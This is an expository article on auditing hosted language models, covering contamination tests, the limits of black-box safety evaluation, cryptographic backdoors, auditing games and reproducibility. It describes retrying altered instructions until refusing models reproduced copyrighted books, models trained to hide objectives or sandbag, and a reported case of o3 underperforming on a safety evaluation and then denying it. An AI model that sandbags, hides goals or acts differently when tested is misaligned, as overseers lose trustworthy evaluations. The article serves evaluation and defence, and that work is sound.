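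$$\text{Min-K}(x)=\frac{1}{E}\sum_{x_i\in\text{lowest }k\%}\log P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

E, the number of tokens kept, is 2 for a ten-token sentence when k = 20. If those tokens have logprobs of −9 and −7, the score is their average, −8. If the logprobs are −4 and −3, the score is −3.5, and the sentence is more likely to have been in the training data.

Shi and colleagues tested this method on 394 Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 and 394 created after the start of 2023, too late for the models' training. The average AUC, here the probability that an old page scores higher than a new one, was 0.72, compared with 0.67 for perplexity. The method had a lower AUC, 0.599, in *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026), a comparison that tested whole datasets instead of single pages.

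Shi and colleagues' method needs prompt logprobs, although they call their setting black-box. Newer variants, including the one in *Gap-K%* (2026), need them too. Repeated sampling can't replace these logprobs, because the score depends on tokens that the model rarely produces.

### The ordering test

Benchmark files list their questions in a fixed order, which usually has no meaning. A model that has never seen the file should not find that order more likely than any other. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turn this into a permutation test, like the one in logprob tracking. The evaluator computes the log-likelihood of the whole file in its published order and in many shuffled orders. The p-value is the share of all these orders, including the published one, that are at least as likely as the published order. With 99 shuffles,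 it can't go below 0.01. To get lower values cheaply, Oren and colleagues cut the file into r pieces, called shards, and shuffle the questions within each one:

$$s_i=\log P(\text{shard }i\text{ in published order})-\operatorname{mean}\,\log P(\text{shard }i\text{ shuffled}),\qquad t=\frac{\bar s}{\mathrm{SD}(s)/\sqrt r}$$

If 50 shards have an average s of 2 and a standard deviation of 5, t is 2.83 and the p-value is about 0.003.

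To check the test, the researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on data that included ten test sets. The test missed all three sets that appeared once, with p-values from 0.16 to 0.48. It detected all seven that appeared at least ten times, with p-values of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or lower. In a further experiment, detection became reliable when a test set appeared about four times.

The ordering test checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark's questions in their published order than in shuffled orders. An evaluator cannot run it without prompt logprobs. If the published order is arbitrary, a test at the 5% significance level will wrongly flag a model that never trained on the benchmark only about 5% of the time. Text-only tests generally have no known false-alarm rate. However, the ordering test detects only verbatim copies of the file, so it would miss a model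 trained on paraphrased questions.

### Completing a truncated item

The simplest text-only test is to supply part of a test item and see whether the model can produce the rest. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task in SWE-bench Verified, with up to 15 turns per task. Given a short piece of one task description, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task and its solution from the task's ID alone. GPT-5 had the answers and might have given them away, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI gives examples but doesn't report an overall rate. The models may have learned the fixes from the projects' public code instead of the benchmark, but this would inflate their scores too.

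The most thorough completion experiments use books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four hosted models the opening words of a book and asked them to continue it verbatim. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers sent randomly altered versions of the instruction until one worked. They then kept asking for more text without supplying more of the book. The table shows the results for the first Harry Potter novel, counting only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words.

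| Model | Altered instructions tried | Share of book reproduced | Longest passage | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so these results are not a ranking. Most of the other experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. Even the 821 words from GPT-4.1 are strong evidence of exposure, because a model is extremely unlikely to produce a passage that long by chance. The same reasoning applies to a long, distinctive test question, but not to a four-word answer that any competent model might give.

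### Why a failed completion proves little

GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but it had memorised more. Ahmed and colleagues recovered further text by starting again from the first sentence of each chapter and retrying after refusals. The model sometimes refused a request and later fulfilled an identical one.

Training a model not to recite text can hide extensive memorisation. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 81 copyrighted books. Before fine-tuning, the model reproduced an average of 7.4% of each book, counting matches as short as five words, and no passage was longer than 26 words. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full text. Given only summaries of books outside the fine-tuning data, these models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, with single passages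 of more than 460 words. Fine-tuning only on Haruki Murakami's novels led to the reproduction of text by more than 30 other authors. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories led to very little reproduction, which suggests that the models had memorised the books in their original training.

Outsiders could run this test on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro through the providers' fine-tuning services, but not on GPT-6 Astra, which does not support fine-tuning.

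A model can also benefit from contamination without memorising the wording of test items. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of the Olmo 3 model for "semantic duplicates", which pose the same problem in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the CodeForces programming problems. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

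The researchers then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. When the duplicates made up 4 in 10,000 training items, the rate the researchers estimated for real training data, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points. A completion test would probably not have detected this contamination.

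Reinforcement learning, which developers use to train reasoning models, can weaken the evidence further. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Qwen model on half the questions from six benchmarks, along with worked answers. Its average score was 47.2%, compared with 38.4% for a version trained on clean data. After a short round of reinforcement learning on clean questions, most of the ten detection methods they tried became less accurate. The contaminated model still scored 5 points higher than a clean model given the same further training.

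### A test based on single words

Lau and colleagues developed a text-only test that does not require a model to recite anything. The evaluator has the model predict a token in a document twice. The first time, the model gets only the text before that token. The second time, it also gets excerpts from three similar documents in the same dataset. Extra context usually helps with unfamiliar text, but it can disrupt a memorised continuation. The contamination score is the share of changed predictions that went from right to wrong:

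$$S=\frac{n_{\text{spoiled}}}{n_{\text{spoiled}}+n_{\text{corrected}}}$$

For a patent document in the training data of a small Pythia model, the context spoiled 11 predictions and corrected 2, so S was 0.85. For a patent document from 2025, it spoiled 1 and corrected 10, so S was 0.09.

Across 11 open-weight base models, the test separated datasets in the training data from others with an AUC of 0.952, compared with 0.732 for a verbatim completion test. It did not work on hosted models, even with up to 3,200 calls per evaluation. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 usually replied as an assistant instead of continuing the document. For two DeepSeek models and Kimi K2.6, datasets that were probably in the training data scored about the same as datasets from 2026. The test also needs prefill, which Anthropic has withdrawn from its newer models.

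### Altering the questions

An evaluator can reword the questions or change their numbers, then measure how far the score falls. A model that memorised the originals should lose more than one that can solve the problems. But rewording can also make a benchmark harder for a clean model. *CleanScore* (2026) reports that paraphrasing HellaSwag lowered the scores of clean base models by about 21 points. The evaluator therefore needs a control, such as the drop in accuracy A for models known to be clean:

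$$D=(A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{altered}})_{\text{target}}-(A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{altered}})_{\text{clean}}$$

Suppose the target model falls from 85% to 60% and the clean models fall from 75% to 54%. D is only 25 − 21 = 4 points, although the 25-point drop looks suspicious by itself.

*CleanScore* applies its controlled measure to Llama 2 7B models that other researchers had fine-tuned with known amounts of contamination. The measure was 0.187 for models trained on the test set and −0.012 for models trained only on the legitimate training questions. However, a positive result can also come from a difference in form between the original and altered questions, so *CleanScore* uses the test only to support a finding of no contamination. Even that support is limited, because a model trained on paraphrases might do equally well on both versions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists prompt sensitivity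 and differences between model families as other explanations that such tests have to rule out.

### Comparing old questions with new ones

Questions written after a model's training ended can't have been in its training data. If the model does much worse on them than on older questions of the same kind, contamination is a likely explanation. However, new test sets are often small. For a model that scores around 80% on AIME's 30 problems, the difference between two years' scores has a 95% interval of about plus or minus 20 points. One year's problems may also be harder than the other's.

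The comparison works better when a model that has not seen the text has almost no chance of success. At least one of the four models in Ahmed and colleagues' study could continue the opening of 12 of the 13 older books. None could continue a novel published in July 2025, after their training cutoffs.

Outsiders also have to trust the provider's cutoff date. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) calls these dates unverifiable and notes that later training and web search make the cutoff less definite.

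### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that benchmark authors put in their files so that developers can find those files and remove them from training data. If a model produces the string unprompted, it has almost certainly trained on a document containing it, because the odds of guessing 32 hexadecimal digits are about one in 3 × 10³⁸.

The best-known canary comes from BIG-bench, a collection of tests from 2022. *Reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists five models that have reproduced it: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. An earlier post, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, concluded that Google had probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data.

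Reproducing the canary string doesn't necessarily mean that Gemini trained on the benchmark, because blog posts about evaluation also contain the string. According to the later post, Dave Orr confirmed that Google does not filter by canary but removes benchmark data in other ways. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini says that Google filters out text containing benchmark questions, whether or not it has a canary. Gemini could therefore have learned the string from a page that contained no test questions. The test can also miss contamination, since a model may have trained on questions that someone copied without the canary.

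### Giving the questions to the provider

To test a hosted model, an evaluator has to send the questions to the company that trains it. In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) estimated how much benchmark data researchers had exposed this way during ChatGPT's first year. Of 212 papers that ran GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, 90 had used the ChatGPT website, where OpenAI's policy let the company train on conversations. These 90 papers exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks. About 260,000 of the samples (5.6%) came from sets explicitly labelled as test or development data, while most came from datasets that the papers treated as a whole. Some papers also included the correct answers in their prompts.

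The estimate covers data that OpenAI could have trained on, but does not show that it did. It excludes API traffic, which OpenAI's policy at the time barred from training use.

Those terms date from 2023, and providers can revise them, so an evaluator should check and save the current terms for the exact service before each test. A promise not to train on prompts is separate from a limit on how long the provider stores them. Outsiders can't confirm from the model's outputs that the provider keeps to either. If the evaluator uses a gateway or reseller, that company also receives the questions, under its own terms.

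### Private tests, contracts and new questions

Evaluators can keep a test set private, or publish it only encrypted and without solutions. This keeps the questions out of web scrapes, but the provider still receives them the first time someone runs the test on its endpoint. A contract can forbid the provider from storing the questions or training on them, but the evaluator has to trust the provider to comply unless a technical arrangement hides the questions from the provider.

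Testing a model on new questions avoids past exposure. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found signs that Qwen2.5 had trained on popular mathematics benchmarks, and it introduces a program that generates new arithmetic problems of any length. Rewording old questions is less effective. *CleanScore* cites a 2025 study of twenty ways to update a benchmark, in which no method that preserved the questions' meaning made a significant difference across all the benchmarks.

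A less contaminated benchmark can still be a bad one. In February 2026 OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. It later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit suggested that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken, for example because their tests rejected correct solutions.

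An evaluator with a private question set can also test for leakage by splitting it at random, sending only one half to the provider, and then testing a later model on both halves. Random assignment makes the halves about equally hard, so a higher score on the half sent earlier would suggest that the provider had trained on it. With 500 questions in each half and scores around 80%, the gap would have to exceed about 5 points to be distinguishable from chance. If there were no gap, the provider might still have used the questions, because in the MuSR experiment accuracy rose just as much on the half the model had not trained on.

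## What tests of outputs cannot rule out

A test of outputs measures a model's behaviour on the prompts the evaluator sent. Many safety claims, such as the claim that a model never writes sabotaged code, also cover prompts that nobody has sent. An evaluator can disprove such a claim with one bad response but can't prove it with any number of good ones.

### The arithmetic of rare triggers

Suppose a model behaves badly on one test prompt in 100,000 and normally on the rest. An evaluator who sends 10,000 random prompts has only a 9.5% chance of seeing the bad behaviour. If each prompt triggers it with probability ε, the chance that m independent prompts include at least one trigger is

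$$P(\text{found})=1-(1-\varepsilon)^m\approx 1-e^{-m\varepsilon}$$

To keep the chance of missing it below η, the evaluator needs about

$$m=\frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{\varepsilon}$$

| Share of test prompts that trigger the behaviour | Chance that 10,000 prompts find it | Prompts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 300,000 |
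| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 3 million |

These figures hold only if the model misbehaves every time a trigger appears and the grader always detects it. If the model misbehaves on a trigger only one time in ten, the evaluator needs ten times as many prompts. The methods described earlier for estimating rare outputs can reduce the number of prompts, but most of them need logprobs or a behaviour that varies by degree.

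The formula also applies only to the test prompts, and real users may send triggers far more often. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car tested on data with very little snow and then sold to someone in a snowy region. Similarly, a benchmark may contain almost no abusive language, while some users send mostly abusive messages.

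### Srivastava's bounds

Srivastava asks how accurately an evaluator can estimate a model's average harm in real use, on a scale from 0 to 1. A share ε of test prompts and a share δ of real prompts are triggers. L is the difference in average harm between responses to triggers and other responses. For an evaluator who draws m random test prompts, there is always a model for which the expected error is at least

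$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

The proof compares a safe model with an unsafe one that differs from it only on triggers. With probability (1 − ε)^m, none of the m test inputs is a trigger, so the two models respond identically. The evaluator then has to give both the same estimate, which must be wrong for at least one of them.

Suppose that one in 100,000 test prompts and one in ten real prompts are triggers, and that L = 1. After 10,000 test prompts, the bound is 0.023, while the unsafe model's extra harm is 0.1. The bound is conservative, and a tighter argument would double it, because the average error over two indistinguishable models is at least half the gap between them, not a quarter.

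Evaluators don't have to draw prompts at random, though. They can follow up on suspicious answers. For an evaluator who chooses each prompt in light of earlier responses, Srivastava proves a bound of

$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon)$$

The proof uses a secret hash function to scatter the triggers over all possible inputs without any pattern, so earlier responses give no hint about where to look next. With the same numbers, this bound is about 0.000002, or 10,000 times smaller than the one for random prompts. It contains ε instead of δ because patternless triggers are, on average, as rare in real use as in testing. An evaluator who declared every such model safe would be off by only 0.00001 on average. (At ten million prompts a day, that would still mean 100 bad responses.)

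The adaptive bound therefore does not show that a skilled tester would miss behaviour that is rare in tests but common in use. Triggers that many users send by accident usually share a feature, such as a topic, a language or a date. A tester who guesses that feature can test it with a few prompts.

Someone can also produce triggers deliberately. In Srivastava's cryptographic construction, the input is a pair of strings (x, π), and the model misbehaves if f(π) = x. The function f is infeasible to reverse without a secret called a trapdoor. Anyone with the trapdoor can find a π that makes any x a trigger, so δ can be 1, but a random pair of n-bit strings is a trigger with probability 2⁻ⁿ. No efficient black-box evaluator can distinguish this model from a safe one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

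That result depends on keeping f secret. As Srivastava acknowledges, an evaluator who could compute f would choose any π, calculate f(π) and submit the pair. A plain password would work just as well against a black-box evaluator. If a model misbehaves only when the prompt contains one particular string, as long and random as a benchmark's canary string, nobody could find that string by guessing.

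Srivastava also proves a positive result for white-box evaluators. It assumes an activation probe that reports whether the current input is a trigger. The probe's quality is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1, where α₁ is the share of triggers it catches and α₀ the share of other inputs it correctly passes. To estimate average harm to within ε_R, with a probability of at most η of a larger error, it is enough to have

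$$m\ge\frac{18}{\gamma^2\varepsilon_R^2}\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$$

samples from testing and as many from real use. If the probe is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, estimating the harm to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 62,000 of each.

In this comparison, the white-box evaluator has a working probe with known error rates and a sample of real prompts in addition to the weights. The black-box evaluator has no such sample. If one real prompt in ten is a trigger, a black-box evaluator with the same sample would have a 95% chance of finding one within 30 prompts. If they could also grade the responses, about 740 real prompts would be enough to estimate the average harm to within 0.05, far fewer than the white-box formula requires. In this model, access to real prompts can therefore matter more than access to weights.

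Srivastava notes that the bounds concern models built to be as hard to test as possible and do not imply that ordinary training produces such models.

### Backdoors that survive inspection

A password-protected behaviour is a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets whoever planted it change the model's output. Someone with the weights might find the password stored there. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) removes this weakness by using digital signatures. A secret key signs messages and a public key checks the signatures, but forging a signature with only the public key is infeasible.

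The construction by Goldwasser and colleagues works on any classifier. It adds a check that treats one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model outputs whatever the attacker wants. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, nobody without the secret key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. Reading the weights doesn't help to find a trigger, because they contain the public key, not the secret one. Seeing working triggers doesn't help to make new ones either. But someone inspecting the network might notice the signature check, since Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it.

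They also built a backdoor that is undetectable even to someone who has all the weights and the training data, but only for much simpler models. One is a classifier of the form

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Bigl(\sum_i w_i\cos\bigl(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

An honest trainer draws the numbers g_i and b_i at random and trains only the weights w_i. A dishonest one draws the g_i from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret direction. Adding the secret key to an input shifts each cosine by about half a period, which reverses its sign and therefore the classifier's answer. Distinguishing the tampered numbers from honestly drawn ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for a network with one hidden layer.

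For these models, even complete white-box access cannot rule out a backdoor. A customer would also have to verify the training process, including its random numbers. However, the paper does not show that a backdoor can be hidden this way in a language model, which has many layers and whose developer trains nearly all the weights.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes a limit on backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. If a model can learn to recognise the trigger from those examples, a defender can learn to recognise it too by running the same training on similar examples. If the trigger is too hard to learn, the attack fails. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no configuration produced a backdoor that worked for the attacker but could not be reconstructed.

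The defender needs as many labelled examples as the attacker used, including examples of triggers. An evaluator who has never seen the backdoor activate has no examples of triggers. The argument also does not cover attackers who edit the weights or control the randomness of training, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions.

### The hidden-objective game

Researchers use auditing games to test how well auditors do against real models trained to hide something, which worst-case proofs do not show. One team plants a behaviour in a model, and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is.

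In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave four teams a model with a hidden objective of this kind. Three teams found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the successful teams had access to the weights and training data, while the team that failed had only API access.

That comparison can't separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the training data, because the two were provided together. A provider could let auditors search the training data without giving them the weights, and this game does not show how well those auditors would do. The sample is also small, with only one failed team.

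Running a model locally also lets auditors feed it text in any format. Sheshadri and colleagues trace two such techniques to the 2025 game. One has the model write the user's next message, and the other has it continue raw text without chat formatting. Neither involves inspecting the model's internals, but the usual chat endpoints do not offer them.

### Later games with black-box and white-box tools

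Several later studies compared the tools separately, and black-box tools often matched or outperformed white-box ones. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. The secret was a word, an encoded instruction in the prompt, or the user's gender. The auditor was a smaller language model.

The best technique was prefill, which starts the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:". Prefill and having the model write the user's message both succeeded over 90% of the time on the encoded instruction and the user's gender. They did much worse on the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed it. White-box tools also helped, but less. A model may not need to use the secret internally to refuse a direct question, so its activations may contain no trace of it.

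How researchers build the test models can also distort such comparisons. In an earlier draft of the study, white-box tools were unrealistically good at recovering the secret word, because narrow training had left many traces of it in the activations. Cywiński and colleagues fixed this by mixing ordinary conversations into the training data.

In AuditBench, a larger comparison, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour after each investigation. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

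| Tools added to ordinary chat | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Summaries of automated probing conversations | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |
| Prefill, with many generated inputs | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Writing the user's message, with many generated inputs | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Continuing raw text, with many generated inputs | Black-box | 58.0% |

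For the last three rows, another model wrote a varied set of inputs for the agent. Without those inputs, the same techniques did no better than chat. The agent never used raw text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

White-box tools helped on some models and hurt on others. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from descriptions of it and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, the agent did nearly 4 points worse with white-box tools than with chat alone. For the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, no tool of either type beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

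Results for individual cases were just as mixed. On one set of models that were sceptical of AI regulation, chat alone found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. A white-box tool that breaks activations into interpretable features found it in 8, and prefill with generated inputs found it in 15. No white-box tool helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, but having the model write user messages did, because it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

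The three best tools all need features that leading endpoints have dropped or never offered, so the result is less favourable for evaluators of hosted models than it looks. The first row shows the situation of an outsider with only chat access, where the success rate is 35.5%.

Chat alone can reveal a behaviour that is not well hidden. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent holding hundreds of probing conversations in parallel found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an automated agent audit five models. The auditors identified all three that Anthropic had trained to sabotage it and did not flag the two harmless ones. But nobody had trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing, so the result is weak evidence that an audit would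 catch a model that does.

Visible reasoning is another important clue. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted biases about patients' gender, age or race in medical models and had an agent audit 163 of them. Black-box audits were more successful the more often a model mentioned the bias in its reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79. Evaluators lose much of this clue when a hosted model's reasoning is hidden. Three white-box tools improved the results for racial bias, but one of them, honesty steering, lowered the score for age bias by 0.21 on a five-point scale.

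### A game about hidden ability

Black-box methods did worst when the hidden property was an ability. Sandbagging means concealing what a model can do, for example by giving wrong answers on a test of dangerous knowledge. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models. Two did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were harmless but had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives.

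The blue team first had 160 person-hours to examine transcripts, try different prompts and run probes on the activations. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three harmless models. The red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model, so the sandbaggers' wrong answers looked like ordinary mistakes. The probes worked better than black-box methods, but the models' odd habits caused false alarms.

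In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct example from the test restored the sandbaggers' full performance. This was the most useful method in the game, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly.

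If a provider offers fine-tuning, an outsider could try the same approach. But the two sandbagging models came from the same base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for other reasons.

### Trading access for data

Goyal and colleagues tested how far an auditor can replace access with more data or computing power. In each of three audits, they trained small neural networks as auditors and varied each network's access to the target model, number of queries and number of parameters. They ran every combination 64 times.

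The first audit estimated the fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups A = 0 and A = 1:

$$\Delta=\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid A=1]-\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid A=0]\,\bigr|$$

The targets were 1,650 small classifiers trained on artificial data. Access to a classifier's internals made little difference, reducing the average error by 0.01 to 0.03. Using a larger auditor network reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and for the larger networks, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. This makes sense because the gap is defined entirely by outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them to estimate two averages.

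In the second audit, a dishonest developer falsified the answers. When the auditor asked about one input, the developer returned the model's response to a similar input from the opposite class, chosen so that the model was about equally confident in both responses. The auditor had to separate the false responses from the honest ones, and Goyal and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well it did.

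An auditor who saw only the model's predictions did no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50, however many queries they made. A bare "yes" doesn't show which input produced it. Seeing the logit added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer is closest to the input, so it probably retains details that later layers discard. The auditor needed this access to beat chance, but the gains together bring the average AUROC to only about 0.69.

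The targets were 1,500 small classifiers, and the developer supplied genuine activations from the wrong input. A developer willing to falsify answers might also falsify activations, although Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder than falsifying answers. Outsiders can also ask the same question from an account the developer does not recognise and compare the answers, a check the experiment did not include. With a language model, they would need repeated samples to rule out ordinary randomness as the cause of any difference.

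Only the third audit used language models. It tested four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The auditor first learned from labelled transcripts in which a hidden system prompt had told the model either to be truthful or to deceive. It then had to recognise lies in answers to true-or-false questions. The table shows the average AUROC.

| Labelled transcripts | No hidden layers | One hidden layer |
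|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Thirty times as much data almost made up for the missing layer. Nearly all the benefit of access came from the layer closest to the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less to the AUROC on average. Access also helped more with Mistral than with Gemma. The reply text alone gave an AUROC of 0.78 for Mistral and 0.91 for Gemma, so full access added 0.21 for Mistral and 0.08 for Gemma.

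These scores apply to the type of lie the auditor had trained on. On other types, such as denying knowledge of an answer when the user has stated a harmful purpose, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. On one type, the auditor did no better than chance for two of the models. More data often made scores on these other types slightly worse, perhaps because the auditor had learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie instead of lying in general. A high score on known types of lie is therefore weak evidence that an auditor can detect unfamiliar ones, with or without the weights.

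### When the model or provider recognises the test

All the calculations so far assume that the model responds to a test prompt as it would to the same request from a customer. If the model or the provider recognises a share r of the trigger prompts in a test and behaves well on those, the observed rate of bad behaviour falls from ε to (1 − r)ε. The number of prompts needed rises accordingly:

$$m=\frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{(1-r)\,\varepsilon}$$

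If the model recognises 99% of the test prompts, the number needed to test for the behaviour triggered by one prompt in 100,000 rises from 300,000 to 30 million. If it recognises all of them (r = 1), no number of prompts is enough.

A clean result is also weaker evidence if the model might recognise the test. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has the behaviour, and the test has a 95% chance of detecting it in a model that doesn't recognise the test. If no model would recognise the test, a clean result lowers the probability to 0.6% by Bayes' rule. If half of the models with the behaviour would recognise the test and pass, the same result lowers it only to 5.5%. If all of them would, the probability stays at 10%, and the clean result provides no evidence. A bad response would still count against the model in each case.

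A provider that recognises a test can send it to a different model, as described earlier, or return falsified answers, as in Goyal and colleagues' second audit. The model itself has only the text it receives, but it may recognise a test from an artificial scenario or an exam-style question. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier findings that leading models can show awareness of being evaluated and behave differently during evaluations. Cywiński and colleagues describe a case documented by Bronson Schoen and others in 2025, in which OpenAI's o3 deliberately underperformed on a fictional safety evaluation and then denied it.

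A model can also underperform on tests without any intention to deceive. Taylor and colleagues note that a developer might cause this by accident, for example through a shallow attempt to remove dangerous knowledge. The knowledge would then seem to be missing during the test but might reappear with a different prompt.

Besides disguising their requests, evaluators can send matched pairs of prompts, one that looks like a test and one that looks like real use, and compare the responses. A difference is evidence that the model or provider treats tests differently. If there is no difference, the model may have classified both prompts as tests, or neither. Access to a checkpoint would prevent the provider from switching models during a test, but the model could still detect the test from the prompt.

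## Reproducing published results on hosted models

Researchers can check a published result on a hosted model by rerunning the study on the same model, repeating it on a newer one, or re-analysing the original study's saved answers. Once the provider retires the original model, only the last two are possible.

| Approach | What it needs | After the model is retired | What it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
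| Rerunning the study | Code, prompts and the same model version | Impossible | Whether the original measurement was right |
| Repeating it on a successor | Code and prompts, or a full description of them | Possible | Whether the finding holds for a newer model |
| Re-analysing saved outputs | The raw responses | Possible | Whether the grading and statistics were right |

A different result on a successor model doesn't mean the original was wrong. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermiş et al., 2023) uses an older distinction between reproducing a value, a finding and a conclusion. If a prompting technique raised accuracy from 60% to 65% on the old model and raises it from 80% to 84% on the new one, the values have changed, but the finding that the technique improves accuracy still holds.

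Reruns can become impossible within weeks. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports measurements taken between 30 May and 11 June 2026. The first of the 15 models it named became unavailable on 16 June, and 10 were unavailable by 17 August. The raw outputs survive, so others can recheck the scores, but the researchers could no longer test why some of the original runs had failed. Of 11 models that were still available, 8 failed under a tight output limit but gave valid answers under a generous one. A tight limit may therefore have caused the original failures, though this test does not confirm it.

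### When the scorer changes

Perspective API is a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, that rates the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1. Many researchers have used it to grade the output of language models. Jigsaw retrained it without assigning version numbers and told users that it could not announce every update.

RealToxicityPrompts is a dataset of about 100,000 sentences, each split into a prompt and a continuation, that Perspective had scored by September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same prompts with Perspective in February 2023, the number of prompts scoring above 0.5, the usual threshold for "toxic", fell from 21,744 to 11,676. That is a drop of 46%, though the paper gives it as 49%.

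They then examined HELM, a public benchmark that had tested 37 language models by having each continue a set of these prompts. In April 2023 they rescored the saved continuations without rerunning the models. The toxic fraction, the share of continuations scoring above 0.5, changed for 13 models, which caused 24 changes in the ranking. The table shows some of these changes, with the least toxic model ranked first.

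| Model | Toxic fraction in HELM | After rescoring | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-curie-001 | 0.107 | 0.090 | 35th to 23rd |
| OpenAI text-babbage-001 | 0.104 | 0.095 | 32nd to 27th |
| OpenAI text-davinci-002 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 31st to 34th |
| Microsoft TNLGv2 7B | 0.096 | 0.096 | 30th to 32nd |
| Anthropic's model | 0.093 | 0.095 | 26th to 31st |

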